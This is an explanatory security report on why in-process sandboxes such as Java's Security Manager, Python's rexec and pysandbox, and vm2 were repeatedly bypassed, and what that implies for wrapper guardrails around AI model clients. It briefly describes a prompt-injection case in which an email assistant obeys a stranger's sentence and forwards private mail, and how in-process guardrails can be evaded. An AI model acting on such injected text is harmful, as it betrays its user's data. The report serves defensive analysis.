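# Failed in-process sandboxes and what they imply for library-level AI guardrails

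## What are in-process sandboxes and library-level AI guardrails?

An in-process sandbox tries to restrict some of the code in a program while it runs in the same process as trusted code. From the 1990s on, developers of language platforms built many of these sandboxes, including Java's Security Manager, so that an application could load a stranger's plugin, or a browser could run a small program from a web page, without giving that code full access to the machine. Attackers and researchers repeatedly bypassed many of them, and the maintainers of several eventually abandoned them.

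A library-level AI guardrail, or wrapper guardrail, is a library that surrounds or replaces the software an application uses to call an AI model, and checks what goes in and what comes out. Wrapper guardrails are much newer than in-process sandboxes and handle text rather than code, but they also run inside the program whose behaviour they check. To assess whether they share the properties that made the older sandboxes fail, this report uses vocabulary that comes mostly from computer security work of the 1970s and 1980s.

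### What code in one process shares

A process is a running program. According to Microsoft's *About Processes and Threads*, each Windows process has its own range of memory addresses, executable code, open connections to files and other system objects, a security context (roughly, whose permissions it runs with) and environment variables (named settings). Processes on other operating systems differ in detail but are broadly similar.

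Much of the code in a typical process comes from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that someone other than the application's author wrote for jobs such as reading images or sending data over a network. Once a process loads a library, the library's code becomes part of the program. On Windows, all the libraries in a process share one address space, as Microsoft's *Answers to a customer's questions about memory and DLLs* confirms, so ordinary compiled code in one library can access memory that another is using.

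A language runtime is the software that executes programs written in a particular language, such as the Python interpreter or the Java virtual machine. It runs inside the same process as the program. In-process sandboxes looked feasible because a runtime can restrict code more tightly than the operating system does. Programs in a language like Java normally get no raw memory addresses and have to go through the runtime to reach a file or the network.

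A model client is a library that sends an application's requests to an AI model and returns the replies. For a commercial model, it needs a credential, usually an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the paying customer. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrails library has the developer put this key in an environment variable, which is common practice. But environment variables are shared across the whole process, so the image-reading library can read the key as easily as the model client can.

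Raymond Chen, a Windows engineer, explained on Microsoft's developer blog why the operating system does not give each library its own permissions. He pointed out that both Windows and Unix assign permissions to users, not applications, and that a function cannot reliably work out which library called it. The obvious evidence is the return address, the memory location where execution resumes after the call, but Chen objected that it cannot be trusted.

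### A confined plugin and a wrapped model client

An accounting program might load a chart-drawing plugin from an outside company. The plugin needs only some figures and an area of the screen, but without further measures it can do anything the accounting program (the host process) can, including opening every customer's records, connecting to the internet and starting other programs. An in-process sandbox is meant to take those powers away from the plugin while leaving them with the host. For example, the runtime might block the plugin's attempts to open files, or the host might hide the file-opening functions from it.

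In a shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, the developer replaces the ordinary model client with a guarded one. The guarded client checks each customer message before sending it to the model, perhaps for card numbers or attempts to get the model to ignore its instructions. It also checks the model's reply, perhaps for somebody else's address, before the application displays it. The swap takes very little work. OpenAI advertises its client classes as drop-in replacements whose checks run automatically on every call, which covers only the calls the application makes through those classes.

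The sandbox guards against untrusted code that is already inside the process, while the shop's guardrail guards against text that arrives from outside. A customer who can only type into a chat window cannot change the program behind it. Both mechanisms still require that other code in the process be unable to bypass the check or switch it off.

### What a check must do to be reliable

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents a specialist panel's view of what that would require. The panel wanted to defend against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs on the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's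 user is allowed to do.

Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor. It must check every reference, programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If nobody can verify the mechanism, there are no grounds for calling the system secure.

Anderson then applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify, and several penetration exercises had already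 succeeded against it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned experience of this sort into eight design principles. The closest to Anderson's first requirement is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This applies during startup, shutdown, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A sandbox lacks complete mediation if the runtime offers two ways of opening files and the sandbox watches only one.

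Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. An airline example in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper illustrates this. A reservations agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The reservations agent doesn't need the list, so the airline loses nothing by withholding it and has one fewer possible source to consider if it leaks. Similarly, when a software permission is misused, investigators have to examine only the programs that held it.

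Another of the principles concerns what happens by default. A denylist names what is forbidden and allows everything else, while an allowlist names what is permitted and blocks everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured the allowlist because forgetting an entry makes the system refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a forgotten denylist entry lets something harmful through and quite possibly nobody notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter.

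A guardrail that blocks messages containing any of fifty forbidden phrases uses a denylist, and one that passes only questions about orders and deliveries uses an allowlist. Both are awkward to apply to ordinary language, because people can rephrase a forbidden request in endless ways, and somebody has to decide what counts as a question about deliveries.

### Whose authority is it?

A check can run every time and still give the wrong answer if it tests the wrong party's permissions. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) described an example, which he called a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The administrators gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also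 name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no authority over that file, but the compiler did, and used it on the user's behalf. The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a trusted program led into using its own authority for a caller who lacks it.

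Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when the administrators gave the compiler its extra permission. The obvious repair was a denylist that made the compiler refuse the name of the billing file. But the directory held other sensitive files, and Hardy saw that someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Meanwhile, the operating system's rules for opening a file kept growing, until stating them took fourteen logical operators. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. This is a small-scale example of the maintenance burden that was one of the main reasons the later sandboxes failed.

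The compiler had no way to indicate whether it wanted to use its own authority or the user's. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, named this condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compared it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by magic for anyone deemed worthy. Their technical example is the Unix function for opening a file. The calling program presents no credential for the file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

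Hardy favoured the alternative, a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one on. Miller and colleagues argued that capabilities and lists of permissions differ in more than notation, although many people had treated them as the same thing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved the difference formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

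Code in an ordinary process gets almost all its powers from ambient authority. A library can open a network connection because the user running the process can, not because anyone granted it that power for a task. An in-process sandbox has to remove such powers from code that would otherwise have them. A drop-in wrapper guardrail adds a checked route to the model but doesn't try to remove the process's other powers, including access to the API key.

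*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security vendor Semgrep, also predicts that AI agents will make confused deputies more common. This is plausible because an assistant with access to its user's mailbox may read a message from a stranger, treat a sentence in it as an instruction, and forward private mail with the user's authority.

### Security boundaries and safety aids

Software has two kinds of protection: security boundaries, which are meant to hold against an adversary, and safety aids, which are meant to catch mistakes. A locked drug cabinet is like a security boundary. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle is like a safety aid, since it is designed to stop a curious toddler and an adult can open it in a few seconds.

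Microsoft's published criteria for repairing flaws in Windows, last revised in October 2024, define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The boundaries that Microsoft undertakes to defend include the separation between processes, but not the separation between two ordinary libraries in the same process. The nearest listed boundary is the enclave, a protected region that depends on virtualization rather than library code. By default, anything Microsoft has not named as a boundary is not one, and the document names some components that people commonly mistake for boundaries, including one type of Windows container.

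Microsoft places what it calls defence-in-depth features in a class below security boundaries. They make attacks harder but don't reliably stop them, and Microsoft does not by default issue a security update when someone finds a way past one. An example is User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft still ships these features and keeps improving many of them. They are safety aids rather than failed boundaries, and they do harm mainly when people rely on them as boundaries.

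The distinction between preventing accidents and stopping attacks is old. Anderson found that the systems of 1972 gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attack. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excluded features meant to prevent mistakes. They accepted that such features might ensure that any breach was probably deliberate, but said it would be wrong to claim that the features provided any security.

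In practice, a restriction that is hard enough to get around can sometimes serve as well as a boundary. Designers of physical locks compare the effort of breaking in with the resources of the likely burglar. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this principle too, but thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. One reason is that a software bypass, unlike a burglar's skill, is easy to copy. As Chen (2006) explained, a restriction that is laborious to get around deters only the first person who tries. That person publishes the technique or packages it as a library, and everyone afterwards gets past the restriction without effort, perhaps without realising it was there.

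Descriptions of wrapper guardrails do not always make clear which kind of protection the guardrails provide. For example, an OpenAI guide to governing AI agents describes "centralized policy enforcement via an installable package". A developer could read that as a boundary or as a convenient way to give every team in a company the same safety aid.

Which of the two a guardrail can be depends on the adversary. Anderson thought that even the flawed machines of 1972 could support a secure query system, provided that the check covered every reference to the database and that users could only use the query system's facilities, not write their own programs. Preventing users from programming reduced the threat but did not eliminate it, because a determined user could still probe for flaws with nonsensical input. A customer using the shop's chatbot is in roughly the same position. A guardrail that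 every message must pass through could be a real obstacle to them, but its effectiveness would depend on how accurately it classifies what they type. Anderson's proviso no longer holds once a plugin, a third-party library or a program written by the model runs in the same process as the guardrail.

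## How did Java's Security Manager work, and why could it be bypassed?

Sun Microsystems released Java in the mid-1990s, and one of its early uses was the applet, a small program that a web browser downloaded from a page and ran on the user's computer. Anybody could write an applet, so Sun used the Security Manager to keep applets away from the user's files. The Security Manager was a component of the Java runtime that library methods called before doing anything sensitive.

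### From the applet sandbox to a security policy

According to Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, Java 1.0 gave code on the local machine full access to files, the network and other resources, but gave applets from the internet only the limited resources inside the sandbox. The operating system treats the Java virtual machine as one process acting for one user (Wallach and Felten, 1998, *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*), so the runtime had to refuse requests that the operating system would have granted.

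The Security Manager depended on several other defences. Java's type safety kept applets from accessing memory directly and altering the runtime, because it prevents a program from treating a number as a memory address or one kind of object as another. A verifier examined an applet's code before the runtime executed it, and class loaders, which bring code into the runtime, kept the code of different applets apart. If one of these defences failed, an applet might be able to bypass the Security Manager's checks.

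This arrangement was manageable at first because Java was small. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, and Mullan (2021), in *JEP 411*, a proposal from the project that develops Java, says this made it feasible for library code to consult the Security Manager before performing any operation. Java 1.1 then let users trust applets that carried a recognised digital signature. *An Introduction to Java 2 Security*, in Securing Java, describes this as a black-and-white trust model, because trust was still all or nothing and a signed applet got the same powers as local code. The same release expanded those powers by adding database connections, reflection (which lets a program examine and use the parts of other code while running) and serialization (which turns objects into stored data that a program can later rebuild).

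Gong and Schemers (1998), in *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2*, describe the redesign they built at Sun for Java 1.2. A user or administrator wrote a policy that granted permissions to code based on its codebase (the location it came from) and its signers. Most permissions named a target and an action, such as reading the files in a certain folder. For the chart-drawing plugin described earlier, a policy might allow code from the chart company's website, signed with the company's key, to read one folder of figures and connect to the company's server. The runtime placed the plugin in a protection domain, a group of code with the same origin and signers, and attached the permissions to that domain. The policy could now also apply to local applications. Mullan describes the aim as least privilege, with all code untrusted until the user granted it permissions.

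Java's own library was the exception, because the runtime put all of it in a single system domain with every permission. Gong and Schemers considered it important that programs could reach files, the network, the screen and the keyboard only through this system code, because it contained the checks.

### How stack inspection reaches a decision

When one method calls another, the runtime adds a frame for the new method to the call stack and removes it when the method returns. The stack therefore records all the calls in progress. Before Java 1.2, a library method that checked requests had to determine for itself whether its caller was an applet. Gong and Schemers thought this was fragile, because a trusted caller might be acting for an untrusted one earlier in the chain of calls. Java 1.2 introduced stack inspection, which automatically checked the whole chain.

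When a program asks to open a file, the check goes as follows:

1. The library method that opens files describes the permission it needs, such as reading that particular file, and asks the runtime to check it.
2. The runtime starts with the most recent frame and looks up the permissions of that code's protection domain.
3. If the domain lacks the permission, the runtime raises an error and the file stays closed.
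4. If the domain has the permission, the runtime moves to the next older frame and repeats the test.
5. After the oldest frame, the runtime applies the same test to the permissions it recorded when the current thread (a separate line of execution within the program) began. Otherwise code could gain permissions just by starting a new thread.

The permissions available at any moment are the intersection of the permissions of all the code on the stack. A thread started by another thread is also limited by the permissions it inherits from that thread. Untrusted code therefore gains no permissions by calling trusted code. It also gains none when trusted code calls it, for instance when the library calls an applet's redraw method, because the applet's frame is then on the stack.

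Without exceptions, the rule would stop the library from doing routine work. In an example from Oracle's documentation, a program may not open font files but still needs the library to display a document. The library can handle this with doPrivileged, a method that runs a block of code without checking the permissions of the library's callers. If caller *k* is the most recent to have used doPrivileged, the effective set becomes Pₖ ∩ … ∩ Pₘ, and the runtime ignores older frames and permissions inherited from another thread.

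Suppose the chart plugin calls a library method to draw a label, and that method calls another to open a font file. The plugin has permission to read its folder of figures and connect to its maker's server, but not to read fonts. The table leaves out the accounting program's own frames, which have permission to read fonts, and some internal frames that doPrivileged adds.

| Frame, most recent first | May it read the font? | Ordinary call | Text-drawing method uses doPrivileged |
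|---|---|---|---|
| Library method that opens files | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| Library method that draws text | Yes | Continue | Stop and allow |
| Chart plugin | No | Refuse | Not examined |

In the ordinary call, the intersection contains at most the plugin's two permissions, neither of which covers fonts, so the runtime blocks access to the font. With doPrivileged, the runtime checks only the two library methods, which both have every permission, so the label appears. The plugin never gets the font file. It could also call doPrivileged, which is open to all code, but this wouldn't help because the runtime checks each frame's own permissions before determining whether to stop there.

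Whether this is safe depends on how the text-drawing method is written. If it returned the contents of any file the plugin named, the plugin could read the customer records. The check would run and pass, and the library would be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. A programmer who uses doPrivileged must make sure the block is harmless no matter who calls it. The basic version also gives the block all of the library's permissions. Gong and Schemers suggested letting code claim only the permissions it needed, and Oracle's documentation describes a later version of doPrivileged that allows this.

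Stack inspection also ignores calls that have finished. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) gives the example of a trusted function that asks untrusted code for a file name and then displays that file. The untrusted code has returned by the time the runtime checks the request, so its frame is no longer on the stack and the check passes, even though the untrusted code chose the file. The paper concludes that programmers had to deal separately with returned results, shared data and several other kinds of influence.

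Within those limits, the algorithm was sound. Wallach and Felten translated it into a formal logic of access control and proved that whenever it grants a request, the policy and the privileges enabled on the stack justify the decision. But Java's security also depended on library developers calling the algorithm everywhere it was needed, which the proof doesn't cover.

### What published exploits had in common

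In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how attackers escaped the sandbox. The researchers collected 87 exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) from public databases, security-testing tools and a research firm. They tested each one in an isolated environment, discarded those they could not get to work, cut the rest down to the essential code and merged equivalent ones, which left 61 unique, working exploits.

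Of these, 56 achieved a full bypass, generally by disabling the Security Manager, and could then run any code with at least the operating-system permissions of the user running Java. Three disclosed information and two made the system unavailable. The researchers identified nine weaknesses that the exploits relied on, some of which are ordinary features that become dangerous when combined with a flaw. Most exploits used several weaknesses, so the shares add up to far more than 100%.

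| Weakness | What it involves | Exploits | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of restricted classes | Using internal library code that applications are not supposed to reach | 32 | 52% |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Getting the runtime to load code that the program has no right to load | 31 | 51% |
| Unauthorised definition of privileged classes | Getting the runtime to accept the attacker's own code as fully trusted | 31 | 51% |
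| Reflective access to methods and fields | Using reflection to reach private parts of other code | 28 | 46% |
| Confused deputies | Getting trusted library code to make a call on the attacker's behalf | 22 | 36% |
| Caller sensitivity | Using methods that behave differently depending on their immediate caller | 22 | 36% |
| Method handles | Using a second facility, similar to reflection, for calling methods indirectly | 21 | 34% |
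| Serialization and type confusion | Rebuilding objects in states that should be impossible, or passing off one type of object as another | 9 | 15% |
| Privileged code execution | Running chosen operations in a way that passes every permission check | 7 | 11% |

About half of the exploits (31) combined several steps, including the use of a restricted class. Another 28 each needed only one flaw. These exploits are hard to prevent systematically because the flaws were of many kinds and spread across many components. The remaining two broke the rules that keep parts of the library private.

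These exploits usually reached powerful code that had no check, used a trusted intermediary to satisfy a weaker check, or got their own code into a domain where every check would pass. Few defeated the stack-inspection algorithm itself.

The sample is not representative of all attacks on Java. It contains only public exploits, and those with identifiers in the standard vulnerability catalogue (CVE) date from 2003 to 2013. Although the paper describes the exploits as found in the wild, 52 of the original 87 came from one research firm, Security Explorations, so the shares partly reflect what that firm looked for. The study counted only exploits that worked and did not measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, so the 56 full bypasses out of 61 are not a success rate for attackers.

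### Why trusted library code became the weak point

Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor was that people could analyse all of it. The new classes for protection domains seem to come close to meeting it. Gong and Schemers counted about 5,000 lines of code in them, plus perhaps another 5,000 lines changed in existing classes. But the new classes only decided whether to allow an operation, and only when code in the rest of the library called them. The rest of the library was far larger and had every permission.

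*A Security Policy Oracle* (Srivastava, Bond and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to find missing checks by comparing Sun's library with two independent implementations, Apache Harmony and GNU Classpath, which were supposed to behave identically. The researchers' software worked out which permission checks each library performed before each sensitive operation. If two libraries disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. The three libraries together had more than 1.7 million lines of code, and each pair shared about 4,100 public entry points, of which over 230 performed security checks.

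The comparison uncovered 20 confirmed vulnerabilities, six of them in Sun's library, after about 15 years of development. Some let code open network connections or load code libraries without the proper checks. These are failures of complete mediation. There may well have been more, because the method cannot detect a missing check if all the libraries omit it.

A missing check anywhere in the library could give an attacker access to everything the library could reach, because a method for drawing windows had the same permissions as one for opening files. Holzinger and colleagues found frequently exploited flaws in a class in Java's windowing toolkit. Gong and Schemers had foreseen this problem in 1998 and suggested dividing the system domain so that file code would have only file permissions and network code only network permissions, which would have limited the damage from a flaw. Oracle's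 later documentation still describes a single system domain for all the code that ships with Java.

The library's developers relied partly on hiding its dangerous parts. They kept a denylist of packages that application code could not load without permission, and it grew, as denylists tend to. Holzinger and colleagues counted four restricted packages in the first release of Java 7, eight by its update 11, and 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8. Once a program obtained a restricted class, it could often use it without any further check, so a reference to the class worked much like a capability, which grants access to whoever holds it. Capabilities are safe only if they don't leak, and reflection, serialization and the class loaders gave the library many ways to leak them. The researchers recommended proper permission checks on the sensitive operations instead of hiding them.

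### Why implicit privilege was easier to abuse

Trusted code in Java could use its privileges explicitly, by calling doPrivileged, or implicitly, by calling a method that treated library callers more leniently. In *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, a follow-up paper, Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues call this leniency a shortcut. A method with a shortcut checks its immediate caller, or sometimes a few frames, and skips the full stack inspection if that code seems trustworthy.

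In the font example, suppose the file-opening method has a shortcut for library callers. The plugin calls the text-drawing method, which calls the file-opening method. The immediate caller belongs to the library, so the file opens without a call to doPrivileged or a check of the plugin. Gong and Schemers had wanted stack inspection to remove this weakness. Yet the 2017 follow-up found 35 methods with shortcuts in the Java 8 library. Java's developers had added the shortcuts to make checks faster and to avoid requesting privileges explicitly.

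A programmer who benefits from a shortcut may not know it exists. Someone who adds a helper method to the library can give untrusted code access to a sensitive method just by passing arguments along to it. The documentation for the methods rarely mentioned their shortcuts, although separate secure-coding guidelines did list the methods to be careful with. SEI's *SEC52-J. Do not expose methods that use reduced-security checks to untrusted code* gives similar advice to application programmers. Some code even assumed that the relevant caller would be at a fixed position on the stack, so adding an ordinary wrapper method could break the platform's security. Comments in the source warned maintainers not to reorganise that code.

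A call to doPrivileged, by contrast, shows in the source where the privilege begins and ends, and reviewers and automatic tools can search for it. The exploits in the 2016 study fit this explanation. Of the 61, 22 used confused deputies together with methods that depended on their immediate caller. Seven (11%) fell under privileged code execution, and only four of those abused code that explicitly raised its privileges, all of it in IBM's version of Java. The other three got trusted code to carry out the attacker's instructions with no untrusted frame on the stack.

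The difference between 22 and four is some evidence that explicit privilege is safer, but not proof, because the study did not count how many places in the library each kind of mistake could have occurred. Holzinger and colleagues asked for more thorough empirical work.

In their 2017 paper, Holzinger and colleagues also tested whether Java could do without shortcuts. They removed them from 32 of the 35 methods and put most of the library's own calls to those methods, 1,399 in all, inside doPrivileged blocks so that existing programs would still work. The full permission checks stopped all four of their exploits that depended on shortcuts. On a standard set of 12 benchmark programs, the modified library was never more than about 1% slower. The shortcuts therefore carried a serious risk for a speed gain that, by then, would hardly have been noticeable in ordinary programs.

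If the library already contained a helper that exposed a sensitive method by calling it directly, the conversion put that call inside a doPrivileged block too, so the hole remained. The hole would at least be easier to find, and a helper written later would no longer get the privilege automatically.

### Patches that left the cause in place

Attackers paid particular attention to Java in late 2012 and early 2013. *Understanding Caller-Sensitive Method Vulnerabilities* (2015) describes a spike during that period in newly reported flaws that bypassed the sandbox. Oracle issued patches quickly and increased its scheduled security updates to four a year. Cisco's annual reports, cited in a 2017 paper by Holzinger and colleagues, attributed 87% of web exploits in 2013 and 91% in 2014 to Java.

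Faster patching did not solve the problem. The 2016 study found that patches often closed the reported hole but left the underlying cause. An attacker could then replace the blocked step of an exploit with one that relied on a similar flaw and keep the rest. An exploit for Java 7 update 25 still worked, with minor changes, on Java 8 update 74, and the researchers give a similar example from IBM's Java. In another case, Security Explorations reported three of the flaws behind the four shortcut exploits. The vendor's fix still left shortcuts available, and Security Explorations got three of the four exploits working again with slight changes.

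Holzinger and colleagues attributed this partly to the sandbox's complexity and age. It combined more than a dozen security mechanisms, dozens of developers had worked on it for well over a decade, and almost none of its original creators were still in charge. The researchers thought that even the vendors seemed to have lost track of what the mechanisms were originally for and how they were supposed to work together. Some of the repairs they proposed, such as redesigning class loading or reflection, would have broken existing programs. They also talked to Oracle's security team about removing shortcuts, which the team was considering for a future version of Java. By 2021, however, Java's developers had decided to retire the Security Manager, partly because few applications used it and maintaining it took a lot of work.

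## Why did sandboxes inside Python and JavaScript keep failing?

Unlike Java's sandbox, which relied mainly on permission checks, sandboxes for Python and JavaScript relied mainly on hiding the full runtime from untrusted code. Developers gave the code a reduced set of names and objects, then tried to block every language feature that led back to the runtime.

### Hidden names, reachable objects

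In Python, a program opens a file by calling the built-in function "open". The runtime looks up this name in a namespace, a table that links names to objects. To confine the chart plugin from the earlier example, a sandbox developer could start with an empty namespace and add functions for arithmetic and text, leaving out any that open files, use the network or load more library code. If the plugin tries to call "open", the lookup fails.

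This looks like the capability approach Hardy favoured, since the plugin can use only what someone has given it. But the file-opening function is still in the process, because the accounting program needs it, and many other objects refer to it directly or through a chain of references.

Reflection lets a program follow those chains. Attackers used it against Java too, but in Python and JavaScript it is part of everyday programming, and debuggers, testing tools and error messages depend on it. A program can look up an object's class, that class's parent classes, and the function calls in progress when an error occurred. Each result is another object the program can examine in the same way.

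A plugin can reach every object the host gives it, and everything it can get to from those objects by following any number of references. The sandbox works only if none of these objects can open files, start programs or use the host's other powers. Removing a name from the namespace takes away one direct reference, but the plugin may still reach the same object through others. The developer has to cut every path to such objects through a network that includes the whole runtime, because an attacker needs only one. The network also changes as the program runs. For example, an error creates new objects that describe what went wrong.

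A sandbox lacks complete mediation if it leaves a path unchecked. Such paths are much harder to list than the public entry points that Srivastava and colleagues compared in Java.

### Python's padded cell

Python came with two sandboxing modules, rexec and Bastion. The official documentation, *Restricted Execution*, describes a trusted supervisor that creates a "padded cell" for untrusted code and decides which interfaces that code can use to reach sensitive resources. According to *Python*, a chapter in an online book about secure programming, rexec was mainly for running applets and other code from elsewhere, while Bastion restricted access to a single object.

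Python 2.2 introduced new-style classes, which changed how built-in types and user-defined classes fit together, and nobody adapted rexec to them. Germano (2003), in *Security and the rexec module*, passed on a notice about this to the Python programmers working on Blender, a 3D graphics program. According to the notice, rexec had also never had an exhaustive security audit.

On 6 January 2003 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, announced that he would disable both modules in Python 2.3 and in the next release of 2.2. Van Rossum (2003), in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, explained that people had reported serious security problems and the project did not have the resources to fix them. Older versions had known problems too, but he described the holes that came with 2.2 as "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through".

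More resources might not have saved the modules, since the documentation describes the holes as "not readily fixable". Removing the modules also caused trouble for other projects. PL/Python, a PostgreSQL extension for writing database functions in Python, used rexec to restrict those functions. Reifschneider warned PL/Python users in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+* that the next release of Python, due the following Friday, would disable rexec.

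### Three years of pysandbox

In 2010 a programmer known as Tav wrote a small Python sandbox that hid sensitive attributes (the named parts of an object) and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner still thought the idea was promising, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox 1.0 in June of that year. Coghlan (2013) recalled in *The pysandbox project is broken* that Stinner had proposed a sturdier replacement for rexec and Bastion and wanted to prove doubters, including Coghlan, wrong. Stinner hoped pysandbox would eventually become part of CPython, the standard version of Python.

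Pysandbox ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) explained that it used an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes. This mixture is understandable because Python has a manageable number of built-in functions, but ordinary code uses so many attributes that an allowlist of them would be long and would break many programs.

A chat bot on a French Python channel ran people's code in pysandbox, and most of its users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox. Stinner's post-mortem, *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), lists the main flaws and what he did about them.

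| When | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after version 1.0 | Untrusted code could change the table of built-in functions and so replace the sandbox's own protections | Block common ways of removing entries from any such table |
| Just after that repair | Another method could change the same table | Block that method |
| Seven months later | The time limit did not work on long calculations in Python's compiled C code, and a known bug let untrusted code crash the interpreter | Remove the time limit, and block one more attribute (except on Python 2.5, where a different bug prevented this) |
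| Autumn 2013 | A built-in function could disclose lines from any file through its error messages | Block the function by default |
| Autumn 2013 | The record of calls in progress led back to the trusted code's names | Block three more attributes |

Participants in a public security challenge found the last two flaws in less than a day. One involved a function that the allowlist permitted, and the other involved attributes that the denylist had missed.

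Stinner regarded the error-message flaw as proof that nobody could put a sandbox inside CPython. The function was not meant for reading files, but when it rejected a piece of code, Python's error reporting displayed the faulty line. The error-reporting code acted as a confused deputy, reading that line from disk with the authority of the whole process. Blocking the file-opening function was not enough, because other functions opened files as part of other tasks. Stinner could have stopped the leak by removing source lines from Python's error messages, but he ruled that out as unacceptable.

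He also pointed out that one bug anywhere in Python's core could be enough for an escape. Two directories of that core in Python 3.4 contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Reviewing every line of pysandbox itself would have covered only a small part of the code its security depended on, so pysandbox fell far short of Anderson's third requirement.

The protections also left little of Python usable. Untrusted code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, one of the language's basic data structures. The host couldn't pass its own objects into the sandbox, so the chart plugin would have had trouble receiving its figures. Stinner concluded that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". Developers couldn't turn off the protections they found inconvenient, because the sandbox's security depended on all of them.

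He had also started a version that ran untrusted code in a separate process, partly so that a crash would not take down the application, but he abandoned that too. He advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, for instance with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a process can ask the operating system to do. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, already had a sandbox with a similar design. The warning on pysandbox's page also says to run Python in a sandbox, "not the opposite".

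This was one developer's spare-time project, so its failure does not prove that a large, well-funded team would fail too. Stinner himself thought that enough protections might be possible with a lot of work, but that they would make the sandbox even harder to use. Experienced Python developers nevertheless agreed with the diagnosis. Coghlan replied that the only mechanisms he even remotely trusted were those provided by the platform, such as Linux containers, and that even Lua, a much smaller language, was hard to secure inside a process. Van Rossum called Stinner's admission of defeat courageous and said that negative results needed publishing.

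Some programmers had seen a more modest use for such sandboxes from the start. In a 2010 discussion quoted in *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010), one participant assumed that Google had an operating-system barrier behind any Python sandbox it ran. Programmers would then use the language-level sandbox mostly to learn what they could and couldn't do. In that role it would be a safety aid, and a bypass would matter much less.

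### vm2 and its proxies

JavaScript provides a longer test, with many more users. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and the vm2 library runs untrusted JavaScript inside a Node.js process. Patrik Simek started vm2 in about 2014. By 2023 more than 200,000 projects on GitHub used it, according to *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023), an article by an analyst at Semgrep.

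Node.js has a built-in module that gives code its own set of global names, but the code can easily escape from it. Simek added a layer of JavaScript proxies, which are objects that stand in for others and intercept attempts to read, change or call them. When the host passes an object into the sandbox, vm2 is supposed to wrap it in a proxy so the untrusted code never holds the original. vm2 also replaces the function that loads library modules, so developers can choose which modules the sandbox may use.

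This design was more ambitious than pysandbox. The host and the untrusted code could share live objects and call each other's functions quickly, which a sandbox in a separate process can't easily offer. The proxy layer resembled a reference monitor because it was meant to check every interaction between the two sides, but it could check only those that went through it. If a single host object reached the sandbox without a proxy, untrusted code could often follow its references to the rest of the host.

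Researchers found many ways to obtain such an object. In the year to July 2023, the project published eight security advisories, seven of them within four months, and almost all described escapes. Vonblankenburg notes that the project had published none in its first eight years, but a user named Cris had listed eight past breakouts and asked the maintainers to publish advisories for them.

In May 2023 Seunghyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab reported a flaw that Lee and the maintainers could not fix satisfactorily, and in July they gave up. In vm2's *Discontinued*, Simek blamed the growing complexity of Node.js and said that repairing the latest escape seemed impossible. XmiliaH, who had maintained the library for four years, explained that Node.js was intercepting some calls from the sandbox before vm2 could wrap their arguments in proxies. Fixing this would have required changing the whole sandboxing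 strategy.

Users in the same discussion suggested simpler repairs. One asked about rejecting any code that contained certain suspicious words, but XmiliaH replied that there were many other ways to make the same calls. Another had cut the sandbox down to two basic kinds of object, which was enough for the very simple code they needed to run, and reported that none of the published exploits worked any more. Stinner had faced the same trade-off. Testing against known exploits also cannot rule out new ones.

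### The revival and the advisories of 2026

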